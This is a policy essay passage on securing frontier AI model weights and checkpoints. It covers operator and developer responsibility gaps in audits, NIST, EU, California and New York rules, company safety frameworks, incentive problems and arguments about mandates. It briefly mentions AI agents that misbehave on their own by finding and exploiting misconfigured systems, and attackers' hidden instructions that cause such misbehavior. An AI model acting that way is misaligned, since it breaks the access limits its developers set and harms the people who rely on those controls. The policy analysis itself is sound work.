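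Security certificates tend to hide the gap. An operator will often have a SOC 2 report, which gives an outside accounting firm's opinion on the company's controls, and an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, which confirms that the company manages security systematically. The stated scope of both is normally the operator's own systems. A SOC 2 report may also list controls that the auditor assumed customers had in place but did not test.

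Suppose a developer rents a building full of accelerators from an operator with both certificates. The developer's staff log in with passwords and phone codes, and a contractor who left last year still has a working account. An attacker takes over that account, finds that it has access to checkpoints, and copies one to an outside storage service that the developer often uses.

| Control | Whose job it was | Who had checked it |
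|---|---|---|
| Guards, locked racks and firmware updates | Operator | Operator's auditor |
| Closing the accounts of the operator's former staff | Operator | Operator's auditor |
| Closing the accounts of the developer's former contractors | Developer | Nobody |
| Logins that resist phishing | Developer | Nobody |
| An alarm for unusual copying of checkpoints | Each thought it was the other's | Nobody |

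Every statement in the operator's certificates was true. The auditor had tested the control that would have stopped this attack, but only for the operator's staff. If the developer had undergone its own SOC 2 audit, the auditor might have found the old account, though probably not the missing alarm.

A better contract would assign each control to one company and specify what evidence that company must give the other. The two companies could also hire testers to simulate an attack that starts with a stolen developer login and see which company notices first. An operator has little reason to offer such a contract unless asked, because customers can blame it for failing to raise an alarm it promised.

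The same uncertainty affects the response to AI incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the findings of a meeting of more than 400 people from government, industry and universities. Its list of future work includes clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the term US agencies now use for advanced AI.)

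### What the data center standards leave out

The US government's AI Action Plan called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers. The NIST draft by Guo and Tomlinson, which lays groundwork for those standards, makes basic recommendations for the computing environment but does not yet contain requirements that an auditor could test. Even after the separate work on buildings, suppliers and operating staff is complete, the standards could leave out most of the developer's laptops, code and research staff.

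Comments on Guo and Tomlinson's draft closed on September 25, 2026, and NIST does not appear to have published a revised or final version by early December. Guo and Tomlinson acknowledge that established standards specifically for AI data center security are lacking.

The law firm Wiley Rein observes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that the draft presents security as a shared responsibility but emphasizes operators more. For example, Guo and Tomlinson want data centers that host a model to try to detect distillation, although the developer has most of the evidence needed. Compliance is voluntary for private companies, but Wiley Rein points out that earlier NIST publications became conditions of federal contracts, so the final division of duties could become binding on federal contractors.

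The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares the most common existing standards with the needs of a data center that trains frontier models. The think tank concludes that these standards still provide a good foundation but that nobody designed them for AI training. Three of the gaps it found are particularly relevant here:

- **Internal traffic.** Many standards assume that defenders can inspect data at a boundary. In a training cluster, most traffic flows between accelerators, in volumes too large for the usual inspection tools.
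- **Checkpoints.** Existing standards do not sufficiently cover the systems that save them, so an ordinary audit could treat a checkpoint as a routine backup.
- **Management systems.** An attacker who compromises the network that controls servers and firmware can spread across the whole cluster.

The foundation recommends starting with NIST's strictest general set of controls, SP 800-53B's "high-impact" baseline, and adding a supplement for AI. Companies could do this now, and it would give auditors something specific to test. But the analysis assumes that one company owns the data center and is its only user, so it does not address the gap in the example, where the controls belonged to two companies.

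### What the law requires of developers

The European Union imposes the broadest duties. Its AI Act applies extra rules to the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the code requires adequate cybersecurity for both the models and their physical infrastructure throughout a model's life. It also covers insider risks. This helps close the gap in responsibility between companies, because a developer cannot avoid these duties just because another company owns the building. The developer presumably has to get suitable commitments and evidence from the data center's operator.

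Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers that sign the code write a "state-of-the-art" framework for managing severe risks and report to the Commission's AI Office on how they have applied it. The Commission says that following the code is not conclusive evidence that a company complies with the rules, and the AI Office makes its own assessment. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce the rules from August 2, 2026 by demanding information or access to a model, or by ordering a recall.

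These are real powers, but the word "adequate" leaves much to the regulator's judgment, and few people have the expertise to judge a frontier developer's security. The experts who led the chapter's drafting wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, with faster hiring and higher pay.

California's SB 53 relies more on disclosure. Mayer Brown (2025) says that a developer's published framework must describe how the company protects unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by "internal or external parties". That wording covers insiders and tampering as well as outside thieves, but not research insights. The framework must also describe how the company uses outside assessors for catastrophic risks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) adds that developers must update the framework at least once a year.

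A company can satisfy much of this law by accurately describing weak security. It may also remove details to protect trade secrets or its own cybersecurity, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. That exception is sensible because a full description would help attackers, but it means the public cannot check the most important claims, so someone with confidential access would have to.

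The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed went further. According to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), it required companies to have reasonable cybersecurity protections, which would let the state act against a developer that was honest about its poor security. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law, so the final duties may differ from those in the earlier text. ARI, an advocacy group, also wants federal agencies to be able to set and update formal standards, because a fixed list of duties soon becomes outdated.

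Federal guidance for developers is more specific but voluntary. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) lists ten practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. They include giving agents only the access they need, restricting ways to copy model weights, working with independent auditors and notifying the government of incidents. The agencies tell developers to assume that agents will often find and exploit misconfigured systems. Johnson's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) calls the document the government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance for the isolated environments where developers test models.

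The practices mainly concern agents that misbehave on their own. If an attacker's hidden instructions cause the misbehavior, as in the earlier example of the failed training run, the agencies do not treat it as this kind of incident. A developer would then need its ordinary cybersecurity plan, and a team that built its response around the new definition could lose time deciding which plan to use.

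### What the companies promise

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that links security to what a model can do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger security controls once a model reaches "High" capability in an area like biology or hacking. An internal safety group reviews the safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership makes the decision. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework recommends RAND-style security levels for particular abilities, starting around SL2 and rising for models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

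Anthropic recommends SL4 for the industry but commits itself to less. Its plans have dates, which makes them easier to check than most. But outsiders know about the delay to its isolated networks only because Anthropic published it.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest score, 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. The scores cover risk management in general, so a company's security could be better or worse than its framework's score suggests.

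Companies often promised to act "as appropriate" or said that they "may consider" a step, and nobody outside can enforce a promise that leaves the decision to the company. Several measured their risks relative to competitors', which could let everyone's standards fall together. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors, and some had weakened commitments without clearly explaining why. At least one company, Anthropic, has since rewritten its policy, so individual scores may be out of date.

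SB 53 makes some of these promises enforceable. Stelling and colleagues report that a large developer can face a fine of up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. The threat of fines could encourage companies to promise less, because a vague framework is harder to violate.

The table compares the rules and promises.

| Source of the duty | Who has to act | What it asks for on security | Who checks |
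|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's data center draft | Mainly operators, voluntarily | Basic protection of the computing environment | Nobody yet |
| Federal practices for AI agents | Developers, voluntarily | Limits on agents, outside auditors, notice to government | Auditors the developer chooses |
| EU AI Act and code | Developers of the most advanced models sold in the EU | Adequate protection of models and their infrastructure | The EU's AI Office |
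| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | A published account of how they protect weights | The state can seek fines, but does not routinely inspect |
| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed | Large frontier developers | Reasonable cybersecurity protections | The state |
| Company frameworks | The company that wrote them | Whatever it has promised | Mostly the company |

A developer can at least combine some of the paperwork for the EU code and SB 53. METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, drafted a sample framework that marks which parts come from each.

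### Why developers may spend too little

A developer pays the whole cost of its security but bears only part of the harm from a theft. If a foreign government steals a model and uses it for hacking, most of the victims will be outside the company. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, calls this a market failure. It argues that a company risks falling behind its rivals if it invests enough to stop top state hackers, so each has a reason to wait for the others.

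A simplified calculation shows the problem. A company that considers only its own interests will pay for better security if:

cost < reduction in the chance of theft × loss to the company

Suppose better security costs a company $300 million a year, including delays to research, and cuts the annual chance of theft from 30 to 10 percent. If a theft would cost the company $1 billion, the expected saving is 0.20 × $1 billion = $200 million a year, which is $100 million less than the security costs. If the theft would also do $4 billion of harm to others, the total expected saving is 0.20 × $5 billion = $1 billion a year. The investment would then be worthwhile for society, but a company that counted only its own losses would reject it.

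These numbers are invented, but they help in judging the remedies. A penalty or reward would have to be worth more than $100 million a year to change this company's decision. Fines of $1 million per violation would be far too small, although bad publicity might add to the penalty.

The Institute for Progress proposes rewarding companies that commit to strong security. The government would set up "Special Compute Zones" where these companies could build very large AI data centers quickly, with faster permits and help in financing power plants. The institute estimates that electricity costs only about 5 percent as much per year as the chips it runs, so the main benefit would be getting power sooner. For a company that would otherwise wait years for a grid connection, this could easily be worth more than $100 million.

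The weakness is that the government's benefits are tied to a data center. If the government attached conditions only to that site, the walls and networks would improve, but the developer's accounts and build pipeline would be unchanged. The agreement should therefore cover every company and system that can reach the weights, even if another company owns the data center. The government would also need a way to withdraw benefits later, because a developer has less reason to keep its promises once it has the permit and the power plant is running.

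### Four elements of a working compliance system

RAND researchers looked for lessons in industries that already have security rules. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, examined seven American systems, in sectors including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts. They found that effective systems had four elements:

1. an organization with the authority, money and expertise to run the system
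2. clear security requirements
3. a way to verify compliance, such as audits or inspections
4. consequences for companies that do not comply

Companies left more gaps when one of these was weak. The federal practices for AI agents have requirements but no enforcement, and SB 53 has penalties but little verification. The EU comes closest to having all four, though its requirements are broad and its expertise is still growing.

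Mitch and colleagues then compared four approaches for AI. The ratings in the table are their judgments and not measurements.

| Approach | How it would work | Security achieved | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory government standards | Congress creates a regulator for high-risk developers | High | High |
| Authorization for federal use | Developers have to qualify to sell to federal agencies | Medium | Medium |
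| Industry certification | A consortium sets standards and certifies members | Medium to low | Low |
| Voluntary collaboration | Government offers help, and companies choose what to use | Low | Low |

The mandatory version would include inspections, quarterly risk reports, whistleblower protection and government attack tests. A regulator could order corrections, impose rising penalties or suspend operations. Federal authorization is easier to start because it needs no new law, but a developer could avoid it by giving up government customers. Its rules would also be less strict, because very demanding ones would drive companies away.

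All three compliance systems apply to developers. That seems the right place to start, because a developer chooses its operator and can demand evidence from it, while an operator usually cannot inspect its customer. But a regulator would still have to examine both the developer and the operator to avoid repeating the mistake in the example.

### Help that only governments can give

Companies cannot easily buy some of the expertise they need to protect their models. Mitch and colleagues suggest that the government share intelligence about attackers with developers and give them access to its attack-testing teams and staff-vetting programs. A government team could imitate a state attacker more realistically than most commercial testers could. A warning that a particular agency is targeting a developer's supplier could be more useful than another general standard.

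*The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a proposal to give AI the same status as sectors such as energy and water. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, would take the lead, and AI companies would gain access to more federal services and tools.

The Frontier Model Forum told Congress in June 2026 that strengthening existing channels would be faster than creating new institutions. It asked for clearer guidance on what companies can share with each other under antitrust and export law, and on when information they give the government might become public. These are reasonable requests, since a developer will hesitate to report a weakness if a competitor or journalist can later obtain the report. The forum's members include Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, so it could also be a useful place for operators and developers to agree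 on how to divide responsibilities.

This kind of support depends on companies wanting it. A developer that expects an embarrassing result can decline the test, and another may receive a warning but lack the staff to act on it.

### The case against mandates

The simplest objection is cost, which would weigh most on smaller developers. RAND's SL4 calls for a security team of about 100 people. If each person costs $500,000 a year, the team costs $50 million, which is 0.5 percent of a $10 billion annual budget but 20 percent of a $250 million one. The largest developers could probably afford this, while smaller rivals might give up or sell to a larger company. A strict mandate could therefore entrench the largest developers, even though it was supposed to restrain them.

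Regulators can reduce this problem by applying the strictest rules only to the most dangerous models, but it is hard to keep the rules that narrow. The EU code's safety chapter was expected to cover about 5 to 15 companies. Its drafters warned that the AI Act's threshold, which is based on training compute, could soon cover hundreds of models, many of them no longer near the frontier.

Mandates can also turn security into a checklist. Staff may be busy proving that they installed updates within 21 days while an attacker uses a login the checklist doesn't cover. Written rules also go out of date quickly. CEI, a free-market think tank, quotes the argument that regulators should avoid rigid rules in such a fast-changing market, and it favors supervised trials of new approaches. CEI was commenting on AI agents in general, but the point applies to security too, since a rule written in 2024 might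 not have mentioned agents with their own credentials.

This is a strong argument against prescribing long lists of products and settings, but a weaker one against testing whether the security works. A regulator could give skilled testers an ordinary employee's login and see whether they can reach the weights, whatever tools the developer uses. Such tests have limits, since a team's failure in a month doesn't show that a state would fail in two years. But a company would find it harder to pass a test with paperwork alone than to satisfy a list of requirements that way.

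Government influence over the laboratories is harder to deal with. An agency that can suspend a developer's operations or withhold its power supply could use that threat to make the company accept military work or change what its models tell the public. Officials who vet staff would gain a say in whom the company hires. Inspectors' files would also become a target for spies, because they would hold several developers' unfixed weaknesses in one place.

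A law could limit these powers by defining exactly what the agency may ask for and letting companies appeal to a court. Independent testers could do the detailed work and tell the agency only whether the developer passed and whether it has fixed any serious faults. The developer would still have to trust the testers, and someone would need to check that they had not become too friendly with the companies paying them.
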